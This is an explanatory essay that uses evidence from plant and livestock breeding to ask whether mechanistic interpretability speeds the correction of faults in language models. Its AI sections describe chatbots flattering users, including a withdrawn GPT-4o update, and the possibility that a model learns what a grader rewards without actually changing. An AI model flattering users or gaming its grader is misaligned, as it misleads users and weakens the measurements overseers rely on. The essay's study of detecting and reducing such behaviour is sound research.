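# Does mechanistic understanding speed up improvement over blind selection? Evidence from breeding and from AI alignment

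## Improving by results and improving by looking inside

Selective breeding changes crops or livestock by controlling which individuals become parents. For most of its history, breeders chose parents on performance alone, such as a bird's weight or a cow's milk yield, and they made large gains without being able to read the DNA behind it. The review *Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules* (Johnsson, 2023) cites a trial in which researchers raised three populations of meat chickens in the same conditions and on the same feed. At eight weeks, birds with 1957 genetics weighed 0.9 kg, those with 1978 genetics weighed 1.8 kg, and those from a 2005 commercial line weighed 4.2 kg. The company behind the 2005 line began to select on genome-wide DNA data only in 2012.

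AI developers now have a similar choice. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come out of training with faults. A developer can work on a fault purely from the outside, by testing the model's answers and retraining it until they improve, or can also study the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. This study is called interpretability, and its mechanistic branch tries to work out what causes what inside the network. It is hard to judge from AI alone whether this speeds up the correction of faults, because the attempts are recent. Geneticists have asked the same question about DNA since at least 1990, and breeders kept records that can help answer it.

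### A breeder and a developer

A maize breeder can sow a few hundred families of plants, weigh the grain from each and keep seed from the best. This works even if the breeder doesn't know why the best families yield more. They may have deeper roots or flower at a better time, or they may just have grown in a wetter part of the field.

The developer's problem in this comparison is sycophancy, in which the model flatters users and agrees with them when it should not. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how Anthropic tried to reduce it in Claude. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people wanted personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Staff then looked for what triggered it. People argued back in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations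 with such pushback but only 9% of those without. So the company wrote artificial relationship conversations around these patterns, had the model draft two replies to each, and had a second copy of Claude grade the drafts against its written principles. It then tested the result on real conversations in which older models had flattered the user. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic cannot say how much of the drop came from the new training data, because much else changed between the two models.

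Looking inside might show the breeder which families yield well because of their genes and which because they grew in the wet corner, or let the breeder recognise a good plant as a seedling, months before harvest. It might show the developer which training data taught the model to flatter, or whether the model has stopped flattering or has only learned what the grader rewards.

### The genetics

A plant or animal's *phenotype* is whatever breeders can measure on it, such as its weight, yield or fertility. In *phenotypic selection*, breeders choose parents by their own or their relatives' measured performance, without DNA data. Breeders would like to know an individual's *breeding value*, the part of its genetic merit that it passes on to its offspring on average. A bull gives no milk, but breeders can estimate his breeding value for milk from his daughters' yields. *Heritability* is the share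 of the variation in a trait that comes from differences in breeding value. When heritability is low, as it often is for fertility, most of the differences between animals come from feed, weather and luck, and the best performer is often not the best parent.

A *marker* is a DNA difference that laboratories can read cheaply and use to track inheritance, whether or not it affects anything. For example, a single changed letter may lie close to a growth gene and so usually be inherited with it. A *causal variant* is a DNA difference that itself changes a trait, such as the variants that leave some cattle without horns. Markers are plentiful, and a chip reads thousands at once. Causal variants are much harder to identify. Johnsson counts thousands of published associations between stretches of DNA and economically relevant traits in farm animals, but researchers have traced only a handful to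 a causal variant. Most of these traits depend on thousands of variants, nearly all of small effect. Neighbouring variants also tend to be inherited together, so several candidates fit the same data.

### Training, testing and reading a language model

*Behavioural training* improves a model by scoring its outputs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one common form, in which developers give the model a prompt, rate its replies, and adjust the model so that highly rated replies become more likely. A behavioural test, such as Anthropic's count of sycophantic replies, also scores outputs but leaves the model unchanged. Both are *black-box* tools, which use only inputs and outputs, and both work only if someone has thought to score the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, after training it partly on users'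 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. The update flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after its release.

*White-box* tools read or change the model's internals. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict some property of the model's state or behaviour. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), for example, uses probes to tell sycophantic replies from others. A *sparse autoencoder* splits the activations into many features, each meant to stand for one recognisable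 concept. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) mentions features for topics and named entities. *Steering* means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) steered SmolLM3, a small open model, along a direction for sycophancy, and an AI judge's sycophancy score for its answers rose from 23 to about 50 out of 100.

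### Three grades of inside knowledge

A breeder with a DNA chip and a developer with a probe both look inside, but neither has to understand what they see. It helps to distinguish three grades of knowledge about a system's internals.

*Prediction* means forecasting an outcome from internal data without explaining why the forecast works. In breeding, an example is *genomic selection*. Breeders record genetic markers and performance in many animals, estimate the contributions of all the markers at once, and add them up for a young animal that has no performance record of its own. Probes also predict, but Naseem warns that an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe picks up. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire. In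 their example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it.

*Location* means knowing which part produces the outcome. Cattle breeders know this for BLAD, an inherited immune defect, and can use a DNA test to exclude carriers. This is an example of *marker-assisted selection*, which relies on a few markers tied to known genes or regions of large effect. In a language model, finding the part requires an intervention, such as steering or activation patching. In activation patching, researchers corrupt the input, restore the original activations one part at a time, and see which part brings back the original answer.

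*Design* means knowing the mechanism well enough to devise a change. Virologists knew how the virus that causes porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome, a devastating pig disease, gets into its host. Researchers used that knowledge to work out which piece of the CD163 gene to delete, and the edited pigs resist the virus. The closest equivalent in language models may be editing single facts, which Naseem describes. Researchers traced stored facts to particular layers, then rewrote the weights there (the numbers that training adjusts) without retraining the model.

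Breeders already distinguish prediction from the two deeper grades. Johnsson calls the two sides the statistical perspective and the sequence perspective. In the statistical perspective, the genome is a table with a row for each animal and a column for each variant, and the entries are used as indicators of ancestry, regardless of what the DNA does. In the sequence perspective, the genome is a long string of the letters A, C, G and T that contains causal variants to find and use. A geneticist may switch between the two several times a day. But most of the practical success so far has come from the statistical perspective, and in Johnsson's judgement it came "precisely by ignoring causative variants".

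Jay Lush, a pioneer of applied animal breeding, expected something like this in 1949. He wrote that not knowing the individual genes was "almost no handicap to the breeder of economic plants or animals", because a breeder who knew them all would do much the same as one who knew the heritability of the trait and roughly how its genes combine. Lush was thinking of choosing parents from an existing herd or crop. His argument does not apply to the CD163 pigs, because no available parent carried their resistance. Even when breeders are choosing among existing parents, prediction without knowledge of causes has limits. An association between marker and trait that holds in one breed can fail in another, where the causal variants differ or are associated with different markers.

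The grade a finding has reached is harder to tell with language models. Yang and colleagues obtained their direction from 450 questions in which a user states an opinion. They recorded the activations for an answer that agrees and for one that disagrees, and averaged the differences. Steering showed that the direction influences behaviour, though unevenly. In another open model, OLMo 3, adding the direction raised the score only from 27 to 28, while subtracting it lowered the score to 16. They then scored training data by how strongly each text activates the direction. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from instruction tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and none came from preference training, where it learns to favour one reply over another. Researchers usually blame preference training for sycophancy.

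Yang and colleagues call these scores suggestive, not proof of cause. That seems right, because the top-scoring texts tend to contain words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may measure a warm tone as much as flattery. Their firmer evidence came from three tests of the models' behaviour, in which models before preference training already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it.

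Fel and colleagues were less successful at tracing sycophancy to its source. They also worked with OLMo 3, but in their test, where the user tells the model that its answer is wrong, preference training did raise sycophancy markedly. Yet an AI judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the training examples, and removing 30,000 pairs of replies that activated their own sycophancy direction reduced the problem only a little. The same direction was far more useful when they added a penalty to training that grew with the model's reliance on the direction when it preferred one reply to another. Sycophancy then stayed about where it had been before preference training, and the model kept the other benefits of that stage. This method falls somewhere between location and design, because it requires a direction that matters but no account of how the model computes with it.

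### How blind is "blind" selection?

The word "blind" refers to what people know, and it exaggerates their ignorance. Breeders without DNA data still had pedigrees and statistical methods. They estimated an animal's breeding value from its own records and those of its relatives, weighting each relative by how much DNA the two should share on average. Full siblings should share half, but the true figure varies from pair to pair, and breeders can measure it with DNA markers. Johnsson suggests that genomic selection can be understood as a refinement of this estimate, which makes the move from pedigrees to DNA chips a smaller step than it sounds.

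Developers can also learn a lot about causes without examining a model's internals. Anthropic's staff used transcripts to discover the role of pushback, much as a breeder can use family records to estimate heritability. So the fair comparison is between skilled work without knowledge of the internals and the same work with it.

Behavioural training scores whole replies, but a procedure called backpropagation works backward from the error through every layer and computes how a small change to each weight would alter that error. Together these values form the *gradient*, which training follows, so the arithmetic is not blind. A breeder with comparable information would have an estimate of how changing each letter of the genome would affect yield. This difference affects how far lessons from breeding apply to AI. The developer, however, learns nothing from the gradient about why the model behaves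 as it does. Fel and colleagues point out that training does not favour one internal feature over another if both reduce the error equally well. On any test where the users are right, a model that agrees with them because they are right will score the same as one that agrees with any user.

### What "faster" can mean

When breeders report that DNA data made progress faster, they may mean more gain per generation or more gain per year. Gain per generation depends on *selection accuracy*, the correlation between the score used to choose parents and their true breeding value. Johnsson reports that genomic data raised this accuracy by 50% for several traits in pigs. Gain per year also depends on the *generation interval*, the average age of parents when their offspring are born. Dairy breeders used to wait until a bull had daughters producing milk before they trusted him, but a prediction from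 DNA lets them use him young. The breeder's equation relates these quantities. The choice of unit also matters for harms, since inbreeding can rise slowly per generation and still rise faster per year once generations get shorter.

Measuring improvement against cost gives yet another answer. Breeders who spend more on reading DNA have less to spend on measuring animals, and Johnsson raises the possibility that they would do best to use a fairly crude DNA chip and spend more on recording valuable traits that are hard to measure. For an AI developer, the cycle is a round of retraining and testing, and the costs are computing power and staff time. If a team spends three months on a finding about a model's internals that saves one round of retraining, the finding may not have sped anything up.

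Each of these rates also depends on which traits are counted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Counting only sycophancy would therefore overstate the rate of improvement.

Finally, looking inside may allow a result that selection could not reach in any number of cycles. Natural losses of the CD163 gene are so rare in pigs that breeders have practically nothing to select. This kind of advantage is harder to show for AI. In the experiments of Fel and colleagues, lowering the learning rate, filtering the data and altering the reward all reduced sycophancy, but the model also learned less from the preference data. Penalizing the internal direction largely avoided this loss. However, the filtering also used internal directions,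 so the experiments did not fully separate inside methods from outside ones, and they covered only the alternatives that one team tried. The method that Anthropic describes for Opus 4.7 used only graded replies, and it still halved the rate of sycophancy.

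## What selection theory and computer simulations predict

A breeding programme takes decades to prove itself, so geneticists usually work out on paper or by computer what a new method should gain before anyone pays for it. Most of these calculations start from the breeder's equation, which gives the genetic gain a programme can expect each year:

gain per year = i × r × σ_A / L

### The terms of the equation

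The selection intensity, i, is the gap between the average score of the chosen parents and the average score of all the candidates, in standard deviations. Keeping the best 20% gives an intensity of about 1.4, and keeping the best 5% gives about 2. The selection accuracy, r, determines how much of that gap reflects a difference in breeding values. If the parents score 2 standard deviations above average and r is 0.5, their breeding values average only 1 standard deviation above the mean. σ_A is the standard deviation of the breeding values, and L is the generation interval. *The revolution in genetic improvement*, an article on the website of the poultry breeder Lohmann, explains that breeders have to derive r statistically because nobody can observe true breeding values.

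Reading DNA changes r and L the most, because it gives breeders a usable score for animals too young to have records. Intensity can rise too, because testing the DNA of a hundred young bulls costs far less than raising milking daughters from each of them. DNA data cannot raise σ_A. Selection gradually uses up the existing variation, and raising σ_A takes new variation from crossing with other stock, mutation or gene editing.

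A less accurate selection method can produce faster gains if it shortens the generation interval enough. As an illustration, suppose that for dairy bulls the selection intensity i is 2 and the genetic standard deviation σ_A is 1. Progeny testing, the older system of waiting for daughters' milk records, has an accuracy of r = 0.9, but a generation takes seven years, so the yearly gain is 2 × 0.9 × 1 / 7, or 0.26 genetic standard deviations. A DNA test on young bulls might reach only r = 0.75, but with a generation interval of 2.5 years, the yearly gain is 0.60, more than twice as much, even though the breeder misjudges more bulls.

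A whole herd improves less than this, because genes reach the next generation along four paths: from fathers to sons, fathers to daughters, mothers to sons and mothers to daughters. The herd's yearly gain is the sum of the gains on the four paths divided by the sum of their generation intervals. Suppose the DNA test changes only the two paths that start from bulls, and the other two each have a generation interval of four years. Mothers of bulls contribute 1.2 standard deviations, and mothers of cows contribute only 0.15, because farmers keep most of their heifers and so select little among them. Progeny testing then gives 4.95 / 22, or 0.23 standard deviations a year, and the DNA test gives 4.35 / 13, or 0.33. The DNA test's advantage falls from about 130% to about 50%. Real programmes can recover some of the difference by testing heifers as well.

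### Markers help most where measurement is poor

Speed is only part of the case for DNA data. Even when both methods take the same time, markers can improve accuracy, and Lande and Thompson (1990), in *Efficiency of Marker-Assisted Selection in the Improvement of Quantitative Traits*, worked out by how much. Their breeder scores each candidate on a weighted sum of its own performance and a marker score, which adds up the estimated effects of the markers it carries. Let h² be the heritability of the trait, and let p be the share of the variance in breeding values that the markers capture. The gain from the combined score, relative to selection on performance alone, is then

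√[ p/h² + (1 − p)² / (1 − h²p) ]

When p = 0, the expression equals 1, so useless markers add nothing. When p = 1, it equals 1/h, because the breeder knows every breeding value exactly, whereas performance alone gives an accuracy of h, the square root of the heritability. The table shows the extra gain for some intermediate values of p.

| Heritability | Markers capture 20% | Markers capture 50% | Markers capture everything |
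|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 129% | 216% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 40% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 15% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 2% | 12% |

Markers that more than double progress at a heritability of 0.1 add almost nothing at 0.8. When the markers capture half the variance, the best weight on the marker score is 18 times the weight on the animal's own performance at a heritability of 0.1, but only half the weight on performance at 0.8.

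*Marker Assisted Selection and Genomic Selection*, an Iowa State University textbook chapter by Lübberstedt, Beavis and Suza, lists expected advantages of using markers in maize that follow this pattern. Markers should add 33% for stalk lodging (broken or fallen stalks), which had a heritability of 0.39. They should add 9% for grain yield, at 0.63, and nothing for grain moisture, at 0.94. Cost matters as well as accuracy. In a comparison the chapter cites, evaluating one family of plants for how much tasters liked the crop cost $370 by conventional selection and $260 with markers. For seedling emergence, which is easy to count, markers raised the cost from $56 to $103.

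So genetic information helps breeders when their measurements of outcomes are inaccurate, late or expensive. If the same is true of AI, looking inside a model should help most with faults that behavioural tests measure poorly, and hardly at all with faults that a cheap test already detects.

However, the top row of the table doesn't show how difficult it is to find the markers in the first place. Geneticists find them by comparing the performance of plants or animals that carry different versions of a marker, so they need good measurements. Lübberstedt and colleagues call this the "catch-22" of marker-assisted selection, because breeders can find the right markers only when performance is a good guide to the genes, and then they don't need the markers. Lande and Thompson had already estimated that a breeder would have to start by measuring and genotyping between a few hundred and a few thousand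 individuals.

Breeders can escape the catch-22 when a few genes explain most of the variation. They can measure one population very carefully to find those genes, then use markers for them to select cheaply for several rounds. Lübberstedt and colleagues doubt that this will work for yield, because different populations vary at different genes.

### Lush's claim and the model of many small effects

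Lush's claim that not knowing the genes is "almost no handicap" to a breeder makes most sense if a trait depends on very many genes. The infinitesimal model, the standard model of quantitative genetics, assumes an unlimited number of genes, each with a vanishingly small effect. No real genome fits this assumption, but the model is a fair approximation for many traits. According to Johnsson, estimates for complex human traits reach tens of thousands of causal variants.

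As a simplified example, suppose a trait depends on 1,000 variants with equal effects, and the good and bad versions of each are equally common. Replacing two bad copies of one variant with two good ones raises an animal's breeding value by only 0.09 standard deviations. If the breeder can identify that one variant and the trait has a heritability of 0.3, Lande and Thompson's formula gives an extra gain of less than a tenth of a percent. Yet an animal with the good version of every variant would be about 45 standard deviations above average. Selection on performance can move a population far towards that level by slightly shifting the frequencies of all 1,000 variants each generation, even if the breeder can't identify any of them. This is how breeders made chickens so much heavier without DNA data.

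Lush extended the claim to a breeder who knew *all* the genes, but the last column of the table contradicts that. At a heritability of 0.1, a breeder who knew every gene's effect and could read every animal's DNA would make more than three times the progress of one who selected on performance. That breeder would also pick different parents, and pick them at birth. Lush was right about any single gene of small effect, and right for the tools of 1949, when nobody could read an animal's DNA and a list of genes would have been of little practical use. But knowing thousands of small effects together is very useful, and breeders needed a way to learn them.

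Geneticists first looked for the genes one at a time. They tested each region of the genome for an association with the trait and kept the regions that passed a threshold of statistical significance. This method misses most of the genes, because small effects rarely pass. It also exaggerates the effects it finds, because an effect whose true size is just below the threshold passes only when chance inflates the estimate. Plant breeders call this the Beavis effect, after one of the textbook's authors. A breeder who selects on these results ignores most of the relevant genome and gives too much weight to the rest.

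Marker-assisted selection therefore remained limited in livestock, where most valuable traits depend on many genes, according to *Effect of using preselected markers from imputed whole-genome sequence for genomic prediction* (2025), a study of Angus cattle. The benefit from markers is nearly proportional to the share of the variance they explain, according to the review *Genomic selection in livestock populations*, and a handful of markers explained little. Johnsson admits that his doctoral thesis, defended in 2015, discussed how breeders might use the regions he had mapped because he didn't realise they had already given up marker-assisted selection for such traits.

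### How genomic selection works

The method that replaced it uses all the markers at once and skips the significance test. Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001) described it in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps* and tested it on simulated data. The technology the method required did not yet exist, according to Genes to Genomes, the Genetics Society of America's blog.

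The breeder starts with a reference population, a set of animals with both performance records and marker data. At each marker an animal has 0, 1 or 2 copies of one version. The model treats its performance as a sum:

performance = average + x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₘaₘ + error

Here x is the number of copies at each marker and a is the effect of one copy, which the breeder has to estimate. With tens of thousands of markers and only a few thousand animals, there are more unknowns than records. Ordinary least squares fails because infinitely many sets of effects would fit the records perfectly, and most would predict badly.

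The solution is to penalise large effects. In its simplest form, the method chooses the effects that minimise the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared effects. The penalty shrinks every estimate towards zero, and shrinks it more when heritability is low and the records are noisy. Effects with more support in the data shrink less, and none has to pass a threshold to be included. This is equivalent to a form of best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP), which breeders already used with pedigrees.

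Once the breeder has the estimates, they can predict a young animal's breeding value from a DNA sample alone. If the animal has two copies of a marker allele with an estimated effect of +3 kg per copy and one copy of another with an effect of −2 kg, those two markers contribute +4 kg, and the sum over all the markers is its predicted breeding value. The breeder mates the animals with the highest predicted values, records the performance of some of their offspring, adds those offspring to the reference population and estimates the effects again.

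Markers can predict a trait without affecting it, because each marker's estimated effect includes some of the effect of nearby causal variants. Geneticists call this correlation between neighbours *linkage disequilibrium*.

Meuwissen and colleagues simulated a genome with markers at regular intervals, grouped neighbouring markers into about 50,000 combinations, and estimated all their effects together. They then measured the correlation between predicted and true genetic values in the offspring of the recorded animals. When they used least squares and kept only the largest effects, as a search for individual genes would, accuracy was 0.32. BLUP reached 0.73, even though it assumed that every stretch of the genome contributes equally to the variance, which was far from true in the simulation. A Bayesian method that let some stretches matter more than others reached 0.85, even when its starting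 assumptions about them were wrong. It improved on BLUP by better describing how effects are spread over the genome, without any knowledge of what individual genes do.

At least one of the three, Goddard, did not expect this kind of method to be the main use of genomics. Johnsson recounts that in 2003 Goddard predicted a "massive research effort" to discover what genes do, followed by breeding programmes with many DNA tests for specific genes. Breeders adopted Goddard's own statistical method instead. TRANSGENE's *New publication*, a page from a research project at the University of Edinburgh, quotes Goddard recalling a colleague's complaint that he was "a geneticist who didn't study genes".

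### Simulated breeding programmes

High accuracy in one generation does not guarantee that a breeding programme will do better over decades. In a simulation, geneticists can run the same programme with and without DNA data and look up the true breeding value of every plant.

In perennial ryegrass, a pasture grass, a conventional breeding cycle takes about 12 years because yield and persistence have to be measured in plots over several seasons. Plots show breeders which families do well, but a single plant's performance is a poor guide to how its offspring will do in a dense sward. *Effects of Different Strategies for Exploiting Genomic Selection in Perennial Ryegrass Breeding* (Esfandyari, Fè and colleagues, 2020) therefore simulated a conventional breeder who chose plants at random within the best families, and compared it with a genomic breeder who chose them by predicted breeding value.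 Markers help most in a case like this, where they replace a random choice. After 25 overlapping cycles, which took 36 years, the genomic programme had gained about twice as much as the conventional one when both reused only finished varieties as parents. It gained about 3.2 times as much when both could reuse promising young plants as parents much earlier.

A wheat simulation found a larger ratio, but it deserves less trust. In *Strategies Using Genomic Selection to Increase Genetic Gain in Breeding Programs*, Tessema, Liu and colleagues (2020) modelled 25 years of commercial wheat breeding and introduced genomic selection in the ninth year. From then on, genomic selection gained about 0.18 genetic standard deviations a year, against 0.035 to 0.049 for phenotypic selection. They describe this as a tripling, though by these figures the gain was about four to five times as large. But their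 genomic predictions were only 28% to 48% more accurate, and the two programmes followed much the same timetable, so the breeder's equation predicts a far smaller difference. They acknowledge that an earlier wheat simulation found a much smaller advantage, and that the results differ mainly because their own phenotypic programme gained so little. They also assumed that the best lines are the same in every environment, which may overstate the advantage of genomic selection.

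The most recent of these studies separates the effects of accuracy and speed more clearly. *Evaluating genomic selection and speed breeding for Fusarium head blight resistance* (Nannuru, Dieseth and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 years of breeding wheat against a fungal disease that leaves a toxin in the grain. Toxin content had a heritability of 0.69, and phenotypic selection was the most accurate method. But genomic selection combined with speed breeding, in which plants grow under long hours of bright light and produce several generations a year, gained 1.7 to 2.2 times as much as phenotypic selection.

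Nannuru and colleagues report that when breeders selected on toxin content alone, genomic selection without speed breeding gained between 6% less and 6% more than phenotypic selection, which contradicts their statement that genomic selection was better in all cases. Still without speed breeding, genomic selection gained 19% to 33% more than phenotypic selection when breeders combined toxin content with two correlated traits. So most of the advantage came from the faster generations that speed breeding allows. Speed breeding does not itself require DNA data, but none of the schemes paired it with phenotypic selection, so the study cannot show how much of the advantage depended on the markers.

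All these multiples come from models in which effects add up and the environment is predictable. Field trials better indicate their real size. Genomic selection has doubled the yearly gain in some livestock programmes, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Is genomic selection able to maintain genetic gain in the future?* (2022).

### Faster gains use up variation

In all these simulations, the faster programme also lost genetic variance faster. The ryegrass programmes that reused parents early kept about 60% of their original variance, while the phenotypic ones kept nearly all of it. In Tessema and colleagues' wheat simulation, about 66% remained under genomic selection and about 90% under phenotypic selection. The speed-breeding scheme ended with 27% as much variance as phenotypic selection when breeders selected on one trait, and with 68% to 75% as much when they selected on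 three.

Part of this loss comes from successful selection, because as good versions of genes become common, there is less difference left to select on. But some variation is lost needlessly. Relatives share markers, so they tend to get similar predictions, and a breeder who takes the top of the list may take several members of one family. Good variants that are rare in that family can then disappear from the population permanently, which lowers σ_A in the breeder's equation for all later generations.

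Over a long enough period, this loss of variance can reverse the ranking. The Wageningen article describes a simulated livestock population under 50 generations of selection. Genomic selection gave the largest gains in the early generations and always beat selection on pedigree-based breeding values, but phenotypic selection, which kept much more variance, could overtake it in the long run. The comparison is by generation, not by year. A programme that uses DNA data to shorten its generations would reach any given point in fewer years, so the reversal may be a distant concern for a dairy breeder but a nearer one for a wheat breeder who gets through several generations a year.

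Breeders can also recover some of the long-term gain that genomic selection would otherwise lose. *Moving Beyond Managing Realized Genomic Relationship in Long-Term Genomic Selection* (2017) compares ordinary genomic selection with two simulated strategies that protect diversity, one by limiting how closely related the chosen parents are and the other by giving extra weight to rare variants. Both produced more long-term gain and less inbreeding. Two further methods, which balance predicted gain against diversity directly, did better still. All of these methods use marker data, which can therefore help to slow the loss of variance as well as speed it up.

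### What a known gene costs later

Knowing an important gene exactly can mislead a breeder in a similar way. The geneticist J. P. Gibson showed this in 1994, and Dekkers and Settar (2004), in *Long-term Selection with Known Quantitative Trait Loci*, explain why it happens.

Imagine that a breeder knows one gene of very large effect and can also measure every animal's performance. The score that gives the largest gain in the next generation is

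score = g + h² × (performance − g)

where g is the value of the animal's own version of the known gene, and h² is the heritability of everything else. The known gene counts in full, and the remaining performance is discounted because much of it is luck. A breeder who selects on performance alone discounts everything alike, including the gene. In Dekkers and Settar's example h² is 0.25, so the informed breeder gives the known gene four times as much weight, relative to the rest, as the uninformed one.

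In a simulation of a large population, the good version of the gene started at a frequency of 10% and the best fifth of the animals became parents. The informed breeder made faster progress at first, but the uninformed breeder had overtaken by the fifth generation. Every animal that the informed breeder chose for its version of the known gene took the place of one with better versions of the other genes. Once every animal had the good version, the informed breeder improved the other genes at full speed again, but never recovered the progress lost on them. If the rest of the trait depended on 10 or 50 genes rather than infinitely many, the informed breeder recovered part of the loss.

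Dekkers and Settar calculated that a breeder who knows a major gene and plans for 30 generations should raise the frequency of its good version slowly and steadily, so that it becomes universal only at the end. For most of the plan, this means giving the gene even less weight than ordinary phenotypic selection does. The optimal plan trails phenotypic selection for the first 23 generations but finishes 0.42 standard deviations ahead. The total gain over 30 generations is more than 20 standard deviations, so perfect knowledge of the gene, used optimally, adds about 2%. But giving the gene too little weight is risky in small populations. In a simulation with 100 animals, breeders who did so lost the good version by chance in more than a fifth of the runs.

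These results apply to a trait of moderate heritability that breeders can measure in every candidate before choosing parents. Markers also have little value for such a trait under the Lande-Thompson formula. A company that has to sell animals next year may reasonably prefer the early lead, and Dekkers and Settar advise commercial breeders against the long-run plan for that reason.

### Adding the causes to the prediction

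A test of whether understanding helps should add only the identity of the causal variants and keep the animals, records and statistical method the same. Comparing a breeding programme that uses DNA data with one that doesn't cannot show whether understanding helps, because genomic selection involves so little of it.

Fragomeni, Lourenco and colleagues (2017) ran this test on simulated livestock in *Incorporation of causative quantitative trait nucleotides in single-step GBLUP*. They simulated 180,000 animals over 11 generations, with 60,000 ordinary markers for 29,000 of them. Either 100 or 1,000 causal variants accounted for all the genetic differences, and the researchers knew every variant because they had simulated them. According to Johnsson's summary, adding these variants to the marker data did not raise accuracy greatly unless the model was also given their true effect sizes. The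 review *Single-Step Genomic Evaluations from Theory to Practice* (2020) reports that accuracy could approach 1 (perfect prediction) when the model included all the variants and assigned each its true share of the variance.

In the simulations, knowing which variants were causal helped little, and nearly all the benefit came from also knowing the size of each variant's effect. But knowing the effect sizes nearly solves the prediction problem, because a breeder then only has to add them up. Outside a simulation, breeders have to learn the sizes of thousands of small effects by recording the performance of a great many animals, which ordinary genomic selection also requires.

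A standard approximation helps to show when the list alone could be useful. If N is the number of recorded animals and M is the number of separate effects the model has to estimate, the accuracy of prediction is roughly

√[ N h² / (N h² + M) ]

Without causal knowledge, M is the number of chromosome segments that pass on more or less independently. With 1,000 segments, a heritability of 0.3 and 2,000 recorded animals, again as an illustration, accuracy is 0.61. If the breeder learned that only 100 known variants matter and dropped everything else from the model, accuracy would rise to 0.93. But if the trait depends on 10,000 variants, knowing them would not help, because the 1,000 segments already summarise them with fewer effects to estimate. Recording 10,000 animals instead would raise accuracy to 0.87 without any causal knowledge. The formula also suggests why adding the true variants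 to 60,000 markers helps so little by itself. If the model treats them like all the other markers, it still has to estimate all the other effects.

With real animals, researchers have mostly had to use a weaker test, in which they replace the DNA chip with the whole genome sequence. The sequence contains nearly all the causal variants, but mixed in with millions of others. The review *Opportunities and computational challenges in large-scale whole-genome sequencing data analysis* (2025) reports little evidence that it adds much to an ordinary chip, although in principle it should beat markers that merely lie near the causal variants. The reason is clearest in cattle, where animals within a breed have many recent ancestors in common and so share long stretches of DNA. A fairly small number of markers can track these stretches. A marker that has a correlation of 0.95 with a causal variant already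 captures 90% of what the variant contributes, so finding the variant itself can add at most the other 10%.

Another 2025 study, *Comparison of genomic prediction accuracies in dairy cattle lactation traits*, suggests why even variants selected as causal brought only limited improvement. When the reference population is small, the estimated effects have large errors, even for causal variants. Distant variants can also be correlated, so researchers may credit an effect to a variant that does not cause it. Some researchers have tried to improve their choice of variants with biological evidence, for example by favouring those that alter gene activity. Johnsson's review reports that the effect of adding such evidence to sequence-based predictions varies between methods, populations and traits, and that it sometimes lowers accuracy.

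There are exceptions. *Evaluation of genomic selection models using whole genome sequence data* (2025), a study of Belgian Blue cattle, cites earlier work in which predictions improved significantly when researchers used *only* the causal variants, especially if these were rare. That fits the approximation, because dropping the irrelevant variants leaves fewer effects to estimate. Identifying causal variants also helps more when they are rare, because common markers on a chip track rare variants poorly.

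According to the Belgian Blue study, predictions that include causal variants should also stay accurate for longer. A marker predicts well only while it is inherited together with the causal variant, and each generation of breeding separates some of the pairs. In the ryegrass simulation, predictions for plants close to the reference population reached an accuracy of about 0.55 by the last cycle, but only about 0.35 for plants two generations further on. For now, breeders deal with this loss of accuracy by measuring new animals every year and re-estimating all the effects.

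## Field experiments that ran genomic and phenotypic selection side by side

Plant breeders can test these predictions in the field. They start from one population, improve part of it using predictions from DNA and part using measurement alone, and then grow the resulting plants side by side. In most of the published trials, the two methods produced about the same improvement. Genomic selection often allowed more rounds of selection but gained less from each, and its clearest advantage was that it needed fewer field plots.

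### Three years of buckwheat

Yabe, Hara and colleagues (2018), in *Potential of Genomic Selection in Mass Selection Breeding of an Allogamous Crop*, compared genomic and phenotypic selection over three years in common buckwheat, which cannot fertilise itself and produces a new generation in two to three months. They wanted more seed per unit of land, which cannot be measured on a single plant, so they scored each plant on an index of seven traits. Stem length, the number of flower clusters and the density of the seed counted most.

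Each August the team measured 192 plants in the phenotypic programme and kept seed from the 12 with the highest index. In the genomic programme they also measured plants in August and read their DNA, then refitted the prediction model and chose 12 plants by its estimates. They then added a round in an off-season nursery, choosing 12 of 48 plants from DNA alone. Afterwards they grew plants from every stage together. The table gives the average index as a gain over the starting population.

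| Year | Genomic, after August round | Genomic, after off-season round | Phenotypic, after its only round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 11.0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 16.1% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 23.4% | 20.9% | 15.0% |

Six rounds of genomic selection raised the index by 20.9%, and three rounds of phenotypic selection raised it by 15.0%. Phenotypic selection gained more per round (5.0% against about 3.5%), but genomic selection gained more per year (7.0% against 5.0%).

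Both differences could be due to chance. The two final populations did not differ significantly. The gap between them is more than twice its standard error, which would usually be significant in a single comparison, but Yabe and colleagues compared many pairs of populations and rightly set a stricter threshold. A bigger problem is that they ran only one population per method. If the 12 plants chosen in some round happened to be unusually good or bad parents, this would have affected all their descendants, and measuring more descendants would not reveal it.

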